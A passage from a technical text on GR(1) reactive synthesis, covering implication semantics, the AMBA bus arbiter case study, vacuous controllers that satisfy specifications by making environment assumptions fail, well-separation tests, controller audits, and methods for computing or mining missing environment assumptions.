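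Any controller that satisfies the strict version also satisfies the plain implication, but the converse is false, as the example with x and y shows. The 2006 paper treated the two as equivalent. Klein (2011), in *Topics in Formal Synthesis and Modeling*, shows that the 2006 paper's method therefore rejects some plain implications that are realizable. This difference, like the causes in the previous section, may also explain why a GR(1) tool returns "unrealizable". Klein proves that the two versions agree if the specification is well-separated, meaning that the system can never force the environment to break its assumptions.

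A designer who wants the plain implication can encode it with two extra bits. One records whether the environment has kept its initial and safety conditions so far, and the other does the same for the system. The safety formulas then no longer restrict the moves. Instead, a new assumption says that the environment's bit is on infinitely often, and a new guarantee says the same of the system's bit. Bloem and colleagues reasonably prefer strict semantics, because a designer would want to know if the system can win only by breaking its own safety rules. However, strict semantics still lets the system use legal moves to make a liveness assumption fail, and it allows any behaviour once the environment has broken a safety assumption.

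### Two hardware designs

Bloem and colleagues describe earlier synthesis work as limited to toy examples such as traffic lights and elevators. They tested GR(1) on two small industrial designs. One was a generalized buffer, an IBM tutorial design that already had a good specification. The other was the arbiter for the AMBA AHB, an on-chip bus standard from ARM. The bus connects up to 16 masters, which start transfers, to up to 16 slaves, which respond.

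The team turned ARM's English description into 4 assumptions and 11 guarantees. One assumption, like the release obligation in Pnueli's arbiter, requires a master that has locked the bus for a burst of unspecified length to eventually lower its request. Another, GF HREADY, prevents a slave from blocking the bus forever by never finishing with its data. The team also had to add signals that the standard doesn't define, such as one that marks when the arbiter decides which master goes next. They used a six-state automaton to state that no other access may start during a locked burst of four transfers. They also added a fairness guarantee, which the standard doesn't require, because without it the arbiter would not have to serve any master.

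Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The standard allows up to 16. Deciding realizability took a small fraction of this time. Most of the time went into constructing the strategy, particularly reordering the BDD variables to keep the BDDs small. The method therefore scaled better for a designer who only wants to check a specification.

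With ten masters, the generated arbiter was about a hundred times larger than a handwritten one, whose size hardly depends on the number of masters. The generated arbiter served the masters in round-robin order because the strategy cycles through the guarantees. The specification was short and readable enough that ARM's helpdesk quickly found errors in an early version.

Later work addressed the growth in two ways. Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov (2014), in *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study*, still considered a large number of masters difficult. They synthesized a component that serves a single master and can be connected in a ring with any number of copies. Filippidis and colleagues kept GR(1) and merged the fairness requirements into a single automaton, which made synthesis significantly more efficient. They also found that the solver has to reorder its BDDs while it constructs the strategy,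 to prevent the exponential growth seen in earlier work. Some of the computational effort in the original study therefore came from how the team wrote the specification and how the tool handled it, not only from the size of the problem.

### slugs and Spectra

Two current GR(1) tools are slugs and Spectra, whose debugging tools appeared in the previous section. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) build robot controllers with slugs and describe its input format, which has one section for each of the six parts of the specification. For the cancel example, `ENV_LIVENESS` contains ¬cancel, `SYS_TRANS` contains the rule that grant must stay off after a cancel or a grant, and `SYS_LIVENESS` contains grant.

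slugs uses strict semantics, but it extends the standard definition by allowing liveness formulas to mention next values. A designer can then write GF(¬grant ∧ X grant), which requires grant to switch from off to on infinitely often, without adding a memory bit.

Both tools accept bounded integers, and Spectra also accepts enumerations, so a designer can write "floor = 3" without encoding the floors by hand. The tools translate these variables into Boolean ones. For example, an integer from 0 to 5 needs three bits, which leaves two of the eight combinations unused. Using fewer Boolean variables makes N smaller, but N only gives a worst-case bound. In the robot experiments of Conner and colleagues, fewer variables did not reliably lead to smaller BDDs or controllers.

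Automata can be awkward to write as logical formulas. Filippidis and colleagues developed a language based on Promela, a modelling language for concurrent programs, that lets designers write the sequential parts of a specification as small programs and the rest as GR(1) formulas. A translator turns both into input for the synthesis tool slugs. For each program, the designer specifies whether it describes an assumption or a guarantee, and whether the environment or the system chooses the next statement when several are possible.

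## Finding guarantees that hold only because an assumption fails

A controller can satisfy "assumptions → guarantees" either by keeping its guarantees or by making an assumption false. A guarantee that holds only because an assumption fails is vacuous. A "realizable" verdict doesn't distinguish useful controllers from vacuous ones, and neither does model-checking the finished controller against the full formula. Strict semantics, which forbids the system from breaking its safety guarantees before the environment breaks an assumption, removes only some of the vacuous controllers.

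### Four outcomes and four goals

On any run, the environment keeps or breaks its assumptions, and the system keeps or breaks its guarantees. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) score these four combinations in several ways in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*. Only the order of the numbers within a column matters.

| Outcome | Plain implication | Preference for kept guarantees | Cooperative |
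|---|---|---|---|
| Both kept | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumption broken, guarantee kept | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Assumption kept, guarantee broken | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The plain implication from assumption to guarantee is true in three of the four possible outcomes, so a synthesis algorithm may return a strategy that satisfies it by breaking the assumption. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and keeps the promise by injuring a player.

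The cooperative scores suit a design in which the "environment" consists of other components that someone also has to build. A broken assumption is then a fault elsewhere in the same product. The last two rows swap places because a component that only violates its own guarantees does less harm than one that also makes another component fail.

The paper sets four goals for a synthesized system:

- Be Correct: keep the guarantees whenever the environment keeps the assumptions.
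- Don't be Lazy: keep the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even after an assumption has failed.
- Never Give Up: if no strategy can enforce the guarantees against every environment, still satisfy them when the environment's behaviour allows it.
- Cooperate: allow or help the environment to keep the assumptions.

The plain implication meets only the goal of correctness. A controller that makes its guarantee vacuous by forcing an assumption to fail violates the goal of cooperation. None of the eleven approaches that Bloem and colleagues compared met all four goals.

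### A controller that never grants

Their example has one input r for requests and one output g for grants. It has two assumptions and one guarantee:

- GF r: requests arrive infinitely often.
- G(r → X(¬r W g)): after a request, no further request arrives before a grant.
- G(r → X g): the system grants every request at the next step.

A controller that always keeps g on satisfies the guarantee and lets the environment satisfy both assumptions. But a controller that never grants also satisfies the implication. After the first request, the environment breaks the second assumption if it sends another request, and it breaks GF r if it never does.

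Strict semantics excludes the controller that never grants. The environment sends one request, and the controller breaks its safety guarantee a step later, before the environment has broken any safety assumption. This violates the specification under strict semantics even though GF r later fails.

If the guarantee is G(r → F g) instead, the controller that never grants wins even under strict semantics. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the controller never violates a safety guarantee. After its first request, the environment can make no further requests without violating its own safety assumption. GF r then fails, so the system need not meet its liveness guarantee. A designer who relaxes "at the next step" to "eventually", perhaps to make a specification realizable, can therefore admit a vacuous controller that the stricter wording ruled out.

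Real tools return such controllers. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) used the synthesis tool slugs to generate a controller for a robot in a maze with two rows of three cells, where only the middle column connects the rows. The robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. A moving obstacle shares the maze and is assumed to visit the other two corners infinitely often. Neither may enter an occupied cell.

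A good controller waits for the obstacle to pass through the middle column and then sends the robot through. The controller that slugs synthesizes waits for the obstacle to reach the upper row, moves the robot into the lower left corner, and leaves it there forever. The obstacle can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption about the obstacle fails and the robot doesn't have to visit its own corners. If the obstacle doesn't move at the start, the robot parks in the middle column instead. All these moves are legal, so strict semantics allows them.

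### Environment-realizable and well-separated assumptions

An assumption is environment-realizable if the environment has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the system does. A solver can check this by swapping the roles, so that the environment must satisfy the formula. The assumptions about requests fail this check because the system can refuse to grant requests, and the assumption about the obstacle fails because the robot can block the obstacle.

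An assumption can pass this check even though the system can force it to fail. Suppose a client must hold its request until it gets a grant, G((r ∧ ¬g) → X r), and must have its request off infinitely often, GF ¬r. The client can satisfy both assumptions by never requesting anything, so they are environment-realizable. But once the client has raised r, a system that never grants forces it to keep r on forever, which violates GF ¬r. If the system is an arbiter with a second client, it then need not meet its liveness guarantees for that client either, because one failed liveness assumption excuses all the liveness guarantees.

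Well-separation, which Klein defines for GR(1) specifications, excludes this case. It requires that from every state the players can reach by legal moves, and against every system, the environment can continue with a run that satisfies all its assumptions. These systems need not satisfy their own initial and safety guarantees.

To test for well-separation, a tool replaces the initial and safety guarantees with "true" and the liveness guarantees with GF false, which no run satisfies. If the system still wins from some reachable state, it can only do so by making an assumption fail. The specification is well-separated if there is no such state. (If no input satisfies the environment's initial condition, the set of winning states can be empty although the specification isn't well-separated.)

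The test uses the same algorithm as GR(1) synthesis. Because q is now false, the part of the formula that required the system to reach q again and again disappears. For a single liveness assumption GF p, this leaves

μR. νS. CPre(R) ∨ (¬p ∧ CPre(S)).

For the client that holds its request, p is ¬r. Each state gives the values of r and g in that order, so in state 10 a request is waiting without a grant. S starts with all four states and shrinks to 10 and 11, where r is on. State 11 is then removed because the client may lower its request after a grant. State 10 stays because the client must keep r on and the system can keep g off, so R becomes {10}. The next round adds nothing, because from the other three states the client can always have r off at the next step. The result isn't empty, so the specification fails the test.

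The assumption GF ¬cancel from the earlier example passes, because no output can prevent the environment from turning cancel off.

Conner and colleagues added an algorithm by Maoz and Ringert to slugs. Maoz and Ringert classify failures by whether the system can force a violation from every legal start or only from some state reached later, and by whether the broken assumption is an initial, safety or liveness condition. In the example of the client that holds its request, the system can force a liveness violation, but only from a later state. The tool can also report a core, a small set of assumptions that fails the test on its own.

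A failed test doesn't prove that synthesis will return a bad controller, because the test result doesn't depend on the guarantees. The first example above fails the test even with the guarantee G(r → X g), although every winning controller for that version must grant promptly under strict semantics.

### Robot supervisors that abandon their task

Conner and colleagues studied how such failures arise in specifications for robot supervisors. These controllers choose the robot's next action, such as moving or grasping, and then receive feedback on whether it succeeded. The study makes six comparisons across four domains: two versions of a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, two versions of a simulated delivery robot, and a quadcopter.

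An unrestricted environment could make every action fail, so the supervisor needs some assumption about success. A natural choice is GF(active → X completed) for each action that can fail, where "active" means that the supervisor has just started the action. This assumption is too weak in the puzzle and the delivery task, because the supervisor has to log every failure before it retries. The action isn't active during the logging step, so the implication is true at that step. The environment can therefore satisfy the assumption while making every attempt fail, and the specification is unrealizable.

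Adding a memory bit, pending, makes the specification realizable, but it also lets the supervisor satisfy the specification by making the assumption fail. Pending turns on when the action starts and stays on until the action succeeds, and the assumption becomes GF(pending → X completed). The environment can only report success for an action that the supervisor has started, so after one failure the supervisor can stop trying. Pending then stays on forever, no success can arrive, and the assumption fails, so the supervisor no longer has to finish the task.

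In one strategy for the delivery robot, this appears as a closed cycle of three states in which the robot repeatedly tries to put an item down and never moves again. The version of the task without doors produced strategies with such traps in all 44 trials, which covered two action encodings and 22 variable declaration orders.

| Comparison | Specifications that failed the well-separation test | Strategies synthesized with the pending assumption |
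|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker, no failures | none | no trap |
| Coffee maker, with failures | only those with the pending assumption | no trap |
| River crossing | all with an assumption about success | no trap |
| Delivery robot, no doors | all generated ones | trap in all 44 trials |
| Delivery robot, with doors | all generated ones tested | trap |
| Quadcopter | only those with the pending assumption | trap with both encodings |

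The same assumption thus caused a trap in some domains but not in others. Every trap came from a specification that failed the test, but several other specifications that failed it still produced usable controllers. Conner and colleagues leave open whether a well-separated specification can produce this kind of trap.

Some of the failures for the delivery robot were false alarms. The specification assumed that the robot never carries two items at once, and a separate guarantee stopped the supervisor from grasping a second item. The test drops the guarantees, so it allows a system that picks up two items and reaches a state the assumption forbids. The team reran seven specifications after rewriting the assumption to restrict the next state instead of the current one. Five became well-separated, and all seven strategies did not change. The other two, which used the pending assumption, still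 failed the test and still had traps.

Synthesis time and memory use were poor indicators of the problem. For the delivery robot without doors, the strategies with traps took 1.4 to 2 times as long to compute as the corresponding sound ones, and peak memory use differed by at most 6%. The well-separation test took less than a millisecond for the coffee maker. For a handwritten specification of the delivery robot with doors, it reached a 12-hour time limit, although deciding realizability had taken about 65 minutes. The test solves a different game, in which the system has no safety rules, so synthesis time does not reliably predict how long the test will take.

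### How the audit finds a trap

The audit examines the synthesized strategy as a finite graph of states and transitions. It first checks for deadlocks and for breaches of the rule that each started action gets exactly one outcome. It then divides the graph into strongly connected components, which are maximal sets of states that can all reach each other. A trap is a component that contains a cycle but has no path to any cycle containing the goal. The search takes time linear in the size of the graph, and the largest strategy in the study had 677 states.

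The audit checks for the goal that the designer wants, which may be stronger than the liveness guarantee in the specification. A strategy passes if every state has a path to the goal. The audit can therefore detect when the robot can no longer reach the goal, but passing does not guarantee that the robot will reach it, because some run may still stay in a cycle forever.

### Repairing the assumption or restricting the controller

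Adding more liveness guarantees doesn't remove the trap. Conner and colleagues tried a guarantee that, infinitely often, the supervisor either has no pending action or is retrying one. For the delivery robot they got the same strategy, including the trap, because the new guarantee also doesn't have to hold once the assumption fails. A safety rule requiring a retry would avoid this problem, but it would also need to specify when the supervisor may give up.

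A simpler repair is to drop the assumption and weaken the guarantee to GF(goal ∨ (active ∧ X ¬completed)), with one such failure condition for each action that can fail. The supervisor must infinitely often either reach the goal or have an action fail. The formula contains no environment assumption that the supervisor could make false. Without memory bits, this was the only formulation that produced executable controllers in all six comparisons with both encodings within the time limit. However, if actions keep failing forever, even with successes in between, the supervisor may never reach the goal.

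Other remedies keep the assumption and restrict the controller. Bloem and colleagues report that D'Ippolito and colleagues proposed assumption-preserving controllers, which never prevent the environment from keeping its assumptions. A more lenient version lets a controller prevent this after some history only if no other controller that achieves the guarantees could have avoided it. A designer can ensure that every synthesized controller is assumption-preserving by accepting only assumptions that the environment can keep whatever the system does. The example of the client that holds its request shows that the environment must be able to keep them from every reachable state, not only from the start.

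Bloem and colleagues call this condition rather strong. For example, it would rule out the assumption about the obstacle in the maze, although a good controller exists for that specification. A designer who insisted on the condition would have to find an assumption that the robot cannot interfere with, or do without one.

Majumdar and colleagues accept such assumptions and change the synthesis algorithm instead. Their controllers must be non-conflicting, meaning that after every finite history, the environment still has some continuation that satisfies its liveness assumptions. In the maze, their algorithm returns the controller that lets the obstacle pass. The algorithm nests four fixed-point computations instead of three, but its worst-case time remains quadratic in the number of states.

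A designer cannot get the same result by adding a formula to the specification and running an ordinary solver. An LTL formula is evaluated on each run separately, while non-conflictingness depends on which other continuations were available. The designer therefore needs a tool that implements the new algorithm. Even a realizable specification may have no non-conflicting controller. For example, if the system must never grant a request, every controller traps the client that holds its request as soon as the client makes one.

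Non-conflictingness is also a weak form of cooperation, because it requires only that some suitable continuation exists. A robot that let the obstacle through only after the obstacle had moved back and forth ten times would still be non-conflicting. An obstacle without this information might never get through, and the robot would then not have to meet its guarantees.

Conner and colleagues mention "kind" controllers as a further development. These controllers avoid exploiting assumptions that fail the well-separation test whenever that is possible. If no controller can avoid exploiting them, the designer still has to change the specification.

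### Checks before accepting a controller

The following checks combine the well-separation test and the audit with a direct check for non-conflictingness:

1. Test the assumptions for well-separation before synthesis. If they fail, ask for a core and look in it for outputs or memory bits that the system controls, as with pending. If an assumption restricts the current state, try restricting the next state instead and repeat the test.
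2. Check whether the environment can still keep its assumptions when it faces the finished controller. In the controller's graph, with only legal inputs as transitions, every reachable state needs a path to a strongly connected component that contains a cycle and, for each assumption GF pᵢ, a state where pᵢ holds. The parked robot in the maze and the delivery robot that stops moving both fail this check. A correct controller that passes it also has, from every reachable state, some run that meets all its liveness guarantees.
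3. Audit the controller for the real goal as well, if the liveness guarantee is weaker. With the guarantee that accepts repeated failures, a controller could pass the previous check without being able to complete the task.
4. Repeat the graph checks for every new controller, even if the specification has only changed in form. Changing the order of variable declarations was enough to make slugs extract a different strategy for one version of the coffee maker. The audit should also come before any step that merges states, because Conner and colleagues found that merging can hide a trap.
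5. Model-check each guarantee without the assumptions. A counterexample shows a run on which the guarantee fails and some assumption must fail too. If the environment could have kept that assumption by choosing different inputs, the designer has to judge whether the real environment would do so. If the controller had left it no such choice, the controller caused the failure.

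## Computing missing assumptions from the game

An algorithm can compute a missing assumption from the same game used to show that the specification is unrealizable. The assumption must be sufficient, meaning that "assumption → specification" is realizable. It must restrict only the environment, and should do so as little as possible, because the controller need not satisfy the specification on runs that violate the assumption.

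Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve. The assumption "false" is sufficient for every specification, and so is the specification itself, as Brenguier (2018) points out in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*. For the specification `out U in`, where `in` is an input, the assumption `F out` is also sufficient, since the system can violate it by never setting `out` to true. Chatterjee and colleagues exclude "false" and `F out` by requiring the assumption to be environment-realizable. Leaving the environment as free as possible is harder to define.

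### Candidates for the cancel example

Chatterjee and colleagues try several assumptions on their cancel example, where every request needs a later grant and no grant may directly follow a cancel or another grant. In each step, the system decides whether to grant before it sees the inputs.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| G ¬cancel | Sufficient, but forbids cancelling altogether |
| GF ¬cancel | Sufficient, but cancel must keep going off even if no request ever arrives |
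| G(req → F ¬cancel) | Not sufficient |
| G(req → X F ¬cancel) | Sufficient, but cancel must go off again even if the request has already been granted |
| G(req → X F (¬cancel ∨ grant)) | Sufficient, and restricts cancel only while a request is waiting |
| The same condition, but only until the system grants directly after a cancel or a grant | Sufficient, and frees the environment once the system has broken its own rule |

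The third assumption fails because a request can arrive while cancel is off. This already satisfies the formula, but the system cannot answer until the next step. Suppose such a request arrives in step 0. If the system grants in step 1, the environment sends a second request in that step, again with cancel off, and keeps cancel on from step 2 onwards. The system cannot grant in step 2 because it has just granted, and cancel blocks grants in every later step. If the system doesn't grant in step 1, the environment keeps cancel on from step 1 onwards, so the request from step 0 is never granted.

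Adding X fixes this, because cancel must now be off at some step after the request. The controller from the GR(1) example, which turns grant on exactly when cancel and grant were both off in the previous step, then grants every request.

### Why there may be no weakest assumption

One assumption is weaker than another if it allows all the same runs and some others. A specification need not have a single weakest sufficient assumption. For the earlier example (out U in1) ∨ (¬out U in2), F in1 and F in2 are each sufficient. A weakest sufficient assumption would have to allow every run that either one allows. But F in1 ∨ F in2 is already too weak, since the system can't predict which input will arrive.

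Brenguier shows that there can even be infinitely many best assumptions, none weaker than another. In one example, the system must eventually send a signal, and the input right after its first signal must have a particular value. For any n, it is enough to assume that the input right after the system's nth output has that value, because the system can wait and send its first signal as its nth output. No solver can determine which n suits the real environment.

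A weaker assumption may also give the environment no useful freedom. For `G(in → X out) ∧ G(out → X ¬out)`, a natural assumption is `G(in → X ¬in)`, which says that `in` is never on twice in a row. Chatterjee and colleagues weaken it to `G(in → X ¬in) ∨ F(¬in ∧ X out)`, which also holds if `out` ever comes on directly after a step with `in` off. This is still sufficient and environment-realizable. But a correct controller never turns `out` on directly after such a step, so the addition only restricts what the controller may do after `in` has been on twice in a row. Brenguier excludes this formula with a stricter condition, ensurability, which requires that after every history that can still lead to a run satisfying the assumption, the environment has a strategy that satisfies it. Once `in` has been on twice in a row, the weakened formula can only become true if the system turns `out` on,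 which the environment cannot force.

### Forbidding some moves and requiring others

The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues marks the environment's moves in the game graph instead of comparing formulas. It first computes, in polynomial time, the region from which the two players could still satisfy the specification if they cooperated. It then forbids every environment move that leaves this region.

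In the example with `in` and `out`, the two formulas conflict as soon as both signals are on in the same step. The algorithm therefore forbids the environment from turning `in` on while `out` is on, until the system violates one of the formulas. In the `cancel` example it forbids nothing, because the environment can always stop cancelling later.

Chatterjee and colleagues also claim that, for a given starting state, there is a unique smallest set of forbidden moves that excludes no harmless ones. Brenguier gives a counterexample in which the system sends o1 or o2 and needs the environment to answer o1 with i1 and o2 with i2. Forbidding one of the two wrong answers is enough, because the system can then send the signal that the environment can no longer answer wrongly. The algorithm forbids both. Its set is the smallest only if the system must be able to win from every position in the region,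 including those it could have avoided.

Forbidding moves cannot express that something must eventually happen, so the algorithm then adds strong transition fairness, which requires the environment to take a marked move infinitely often if that move is available infinitely often. The algorithm first marks all environment moves. It then removes the marks one at a time, restoring a mark only if the system can no longer win without it.

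In the four-state version of the cancel example, where the guarantee is GF grant, the environment has eight moves, since it can turn cancel on or off from each state. The system wins with all eight marked. The algorithm can remove seven of the marks, but it must keep the one on turning cancel off from the state where cancel is on and grant is off, because otherwise the environment can stay in that state forever. On runs where the system obeys its safety rule, the resulting assumption is equivalent to GF ¬cancel, the repair chosen by hand earlier.

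For the original specification with requests, the computed assumption is harder to read. Chatterjee and colleagues could not express it as an LTL formula, so they give it as a Büchi automaton. They synthesized a working system from it, but a designer must read the automaton to decide whether the real environment satisfies the assumption. The assumption is weaker than GF ¬cancel, stronger than the last assumption in the table, and neither weaker nor stronger than the other two that refer to requests.

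### Why the smallest set of fair moves is hard to find

The remaining set of marks is locally minimal, which means that removing any more would make the assumption insufficient. Removing marks in a different order might have left fewer. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deciding whether k marks can be enough is NP-hard, even for Büchi games.

The proof encodes the question of whether a propositional formula with n variables can be made true. The game has one environment position for each variable and one for its negation, and from each of these the environment can move to the goal or away from it. The environment can steer the play to any variable, where the system chooses between the variable's two positions, so at least one of them must have a marked move to the goal. Since only n marks are available, exactly one position per variable has a marked move, and the marks describe a truth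 assignment. The environment can also steer the play to any clause, where the system chooses one of the variables or negations in that clause. The system wins only if the chosen position has a marked move, so n marks are enough exactly when some assignment makes every clause true.

Finding a locally minimal set does not require this search through combinations. Removing marks never helps the system, so a necessary mark stays necessary after others are removed, and the algorithm needs to test each mark only once. Each test involves solving a game in which the marked moves are treated as random. This takes quadratic time for Büchi games and is in NP ∩ coNP for parity games.

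### The weakest assumption for one controller

A result based on counting moves depends on which automaton the tool built for the specification. Brenguier instead compares assumptions by the runs they allow. A sufficient assumption is optimal within a class if no weaker assumption in that class is sufficient.

Each system strategy determines a weakest assumption under which it is correct. This assumption excludes exactly the runs that the strategy can produce and that violate the specification. However, the system may be able to make this assumption fail. To make it ensurable, Brenguier also excludes every run that passes through a hopeless history, one that the strategy can reach but after which it can no longer succeed. The result is optimal among ensurable assumptions if the strategy is admissible, meaning that no other strategy dominates it. Every optimal ensurable assumption can be constructed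 in this way.

Brenguier also considers input assumptions, which restrict the inputs without reference to the outputs. For the specification out U in, the formula F out ↔ F in is ensurable, because the environment can wait for out before it sends in. This assumption makes sense if the environment is another program. If the environment doesn't react to the system, as with the weather, F in makes more sense.

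If the specification is a parity automaton, an optimal ensurable assumption can be computed in exponential time, or in polynomial time apart from the time needed to solve a parity game. Since there may be many optimal assumptions, the designer can guide the choice by supplying scenarios, which are runs that the finished system must allow.

The method can also weaken an assumption the designer has written. Brenguier's example is a sender that repeats each packet until it is acknowledged. A designer might first assume that the network never loses two packets in a row, but a controller built on that assumption is not guaranteed to work after two consecutive losses. The algorithm finds an optimal ensurable assumption that allows everything the original did. For this protocol, it is enough to assume that the network never reaches a point after which it loses every packet.

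Such an assumption restricts the environment only on runs that the chosen strategy can produce, so it may not help a team that later builds a different controller for the same specification.

### Assumptions that keep every way of cooperating

Teams that design several components in parallel face this problem, because each component is part of the environment of the others. Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023) address it in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*. They require an assumption to have three properties:

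- Sufficient: the system can win from every position where the two players could win by cooperating.
- Implementable: from every position, the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does.
- Permissive: every run that satisfies the system's specification also satisfies the assumption.

Permissiveness matters when the environment has a task of its own. In one of their examples, the environment is a component that must stay in a certain state from some point on, which would also satisfy the system's specification. A fairness assumption that requires the component to leave this state again and again is sufficient and implementable, but the component cannot both satisfy it and complete its own task. Brenguier's optimal ensurable assumptions are also permissive, since an admissible strategy never reaches a hopeless history while some continuation could still satisfy the specification.

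Anand and colleagues build their assumptions from templates. A safety template forbids a move, and a co-liveness template allows a move only finitely often. A live group is a set of moves. If the play visits their starting positions infinitely often, the environment must take at least one of them infinitely often. Fairness on single moves is less flexible. If either of two moves would lead to the goal, a sufficient fairness assumption may have to require both, which excludes good runs that use only one. Single-move fairness also cannot express co-liveness. For parity games, the algorithm can make a live group conditional, so that it applies only if the play visits certain other positions infinitely often.

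For a Büchi game, the algorithm works backwards from the target positions. It first adds all positions from which the system can force a visit to the target. It then adds the environment positions from which one move can enter this set, and puts those moves into a live group. It repeats both steps from the larger set until it has covered the region where cooperation can succeed. In the four-state cancel game, the system needs help only to escape repeated cancelling, so the assumption again amounts to GF ¬cancel. For a parity game with n positions, the computation takes O(n⁴) time.

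Anand and colleagues tested their tool, SImPA, on 230 parity games from the SYNTCOMP benchmarks. They compared it with GIST, an earlier tool that computes forbidden moves and fair moves.

| | SImPA | GIST |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time, counting each timeout as one hour | 64.8 s | 1,079.0 s |
| Mean time without timeouts | 64.8 s | 209.2 s |
| Timeouts after one hour | 0 | 59 |
| No sufficient assumption found | 0 | 20 |

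SImPA was faster on every game. The original GIST was no longer available, so Anand and colleagues compared SImPA with their own reimplementation, and the exact speed ratio should be treated with some caution. However, they changed GIST's stopping rule in a way that made it faster. The 20 failures are stronger evidence for the new templates, because they result from limits on what GIST's assumptions can express, not from its speed.

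SImPA was also run on the two-client arbiter from the 2006 paper that introduced GR(1) synthesis, without any assumptions about the clients. It took 0.01 seconds and returned only live groups. The handwritten assumptions require a waiting client to keep its request on at every step, and a client that has the bus to release it eventually. The computed assumption is similar but less strict. If the play keeps returning to positions where client 1 is waiting and client 2 has the bus, then client 2 must eventually lower its request while client 1 keeps its own on. The computed formulas refer to positions in the game graph, so a designer still has to translate them into statements about signals.

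### Eliminating variables instead of solving a game

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) derives such requirements directly from formulas. Each component has a contract that lists its assumptions and guarantees in GR(1) form. The method computes a contract for a missing component from the contracts of the existing components and a target for the whole system. It can also compute what the connected components together require of their environment.

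The main difficulty is removing internal signals that should not appear in the resulting contract. Let φ be a requirement that refers to an internal signal y, and let Γ describe what the other components guarantee. The weakest condition without y that ensures φ is ∀y (Γ → φ). For temporal formulas, this condition may not fit the GR(1) form, in which case the method returns a GR(1) formula that is strong enough but may be stronger than necessary. An exact method based on automata was faster when there were few liveness conditions or many signals to remove, and slower otherwise. It produces a Büchi automaton, which can be hard to read, like the computed assumption for the cancel example.

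*Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) loses precision in a similar way, because it computes assumptions for interacting subsystems as ball-shaped sets when larger sets might also have been sufficient.

The emergency braking case study by Narter and colleagues shows that a handwritten assumption can easily be too weak. An earlier study assumed that the urgent and warning conditions are each off infinitely often. This holds even if the two conditions alternate forever, in which case the car never gets to move. Narter and colleagues therefore assume that both conditions are off at the same time infinitely often.

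### Bounding the environment instead of writing a formula

A designer may find it easier to estimate how complex the environment is than to describe its behaviour in temporal logic. Kupferman and colleagues bounded the number of states in the environment. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2019), in *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications*, bound the input sequence instead. They consider only lassos of length k, which are sequences with a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever, where the beginning and the loop together have k steps. They show that each of the two synthesis problems reduces to the other.

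Their example is an arbiter that must grant every request and never grant two clients at once. It may withdraw a grant from a client that is still requesting, but only if that client will never lower its request. The specification is unrealizable because the arbiter cannot distinguish a slow client from one that has stopped responding. It can distinguish them if the inputs form a lasso of length k, because once a request has stayed on for k consecutive steps, the inputs have gone through the whole loop at least once and the request will stay on forever. The arbiter can then withdraw the grant and serve the other client.

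This works for every k, but the assumption is much stronger than a limit on how long a client may hold the bus, because it requires all the inputs together to start repeating within k steps. With two request signals and k = 10, at most 10 · 4¹⁰ (about ten million) input sequences remain. If a real client holds the bus for k + 1 steps and then releases it, the arbiter will already have withdrawn the grant and violated its specification.

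Bounding the environment also makes synthesis computationally harder. Dimitrova and colleagues therefore propose an approximate version, in which the controller must satisfy the specification on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the lassos of length k. This version can also produce a controller when the specification is unrealizable even with the bound. But the fraction counts every lasso equally, so it equals the probability of success only if all lassos are equally likely. A controller with ε = 0.01 could still fail most of the time if the real environment usually produces lassos from the one per cent on which it is allowed to fail.

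## Mining assumptions from counterstrategies and observations, and checking them

The assumptions in the previous section restrict moves in a game graph, and a designer often has to translate them before judging whether they are realistic. Another group of methods proposes short formulas about the signals themselves. These methods start from a counterstrategy, the environment strategy that defeats every system, and run a loop:

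1. Check whether the specification is realizable, and stop if it is.
2. Otherwise, compute a counterstrategy.
3. Propose a formula that the counterstrategy violates, so that an environment that keeps the formula can no longer follow it.
4. Add the formula to the assumptions and go back to step 1.

Several formulas usually rule out the same counterstrategy, so the loop becomes a search through a tree of alternatives. The search ends eventually, because a fixed set of signals allows only finitely many different GR(1) formulas. But Cavezza and Alrajeh (2016) calculate in *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* that the worst-case depth of the tree grows doubly exponentially with the number of signals. In practice, the search depends heavily on how a method chooses its candidates in step 3.

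### Templates and patterns

In *Mining Assumptions for Synthesis* (2011), Li, Dworkin and Seshia ask the designer for templates, which are formulas with placeholders for signals. For example, the template FG ?b means that some signal eventually keeps one value forever. Their tool fills the placeholder with each signal and its negation, and looks for an instance that holds on every run of the counterstrategy. It then adds the negation of that instance as an assumption. If the environment wins by cancelling forever, FG cancel holds on every run, and the new assumption is GF ¬cancel.

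The designer has to guess the right templates, and the number of instances grows exponentially with the number of variables. Alur, Moarref and Topcu avoid both problems in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* by computing the structure of the formulas from the counterstrategy. Their tool first removes the signal values, which leaves a graph of states and transitions. It then searches the graph for three kinds of pattern that hold on every run:

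- FG A, where A contains all states that lie on a cycle.
- F B, where B is a small set of states that no run can avoid. The tool tests a set by deleting it and checking whether the start can still reach a cycle.
- F(B ∧ X C), where C contains every possible successor of the states in B.

Next, the tool replaces each state with the input values the counterstrategy produces there, using only the signals the designer selected. The negations of the resulting formulas have the GR(1) forms GF ψ, G ψ and G(ψ → X ψ′), and each one rules out the counterstrategy. The tool computes the strongest patterns of each form, so their negations are the weakest candidates of that form for the selected signals.

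### From a counterstrategy to an assumption

Alur and colleagues take an example from Li, Dworkin and Seshia that extends the earlier cancel example. The inputs are a request r and a clear signal c, which works like cancel. The outputs are a grant g and a signal v that marks the grant as valid. The guarantees are G(r → X F g), G((c ∨ g) → X ¬g), G(c → ¬v) and GF(g ∧ v). The system can therefore give a valid grant only if c is off both at that step and at the step before it.

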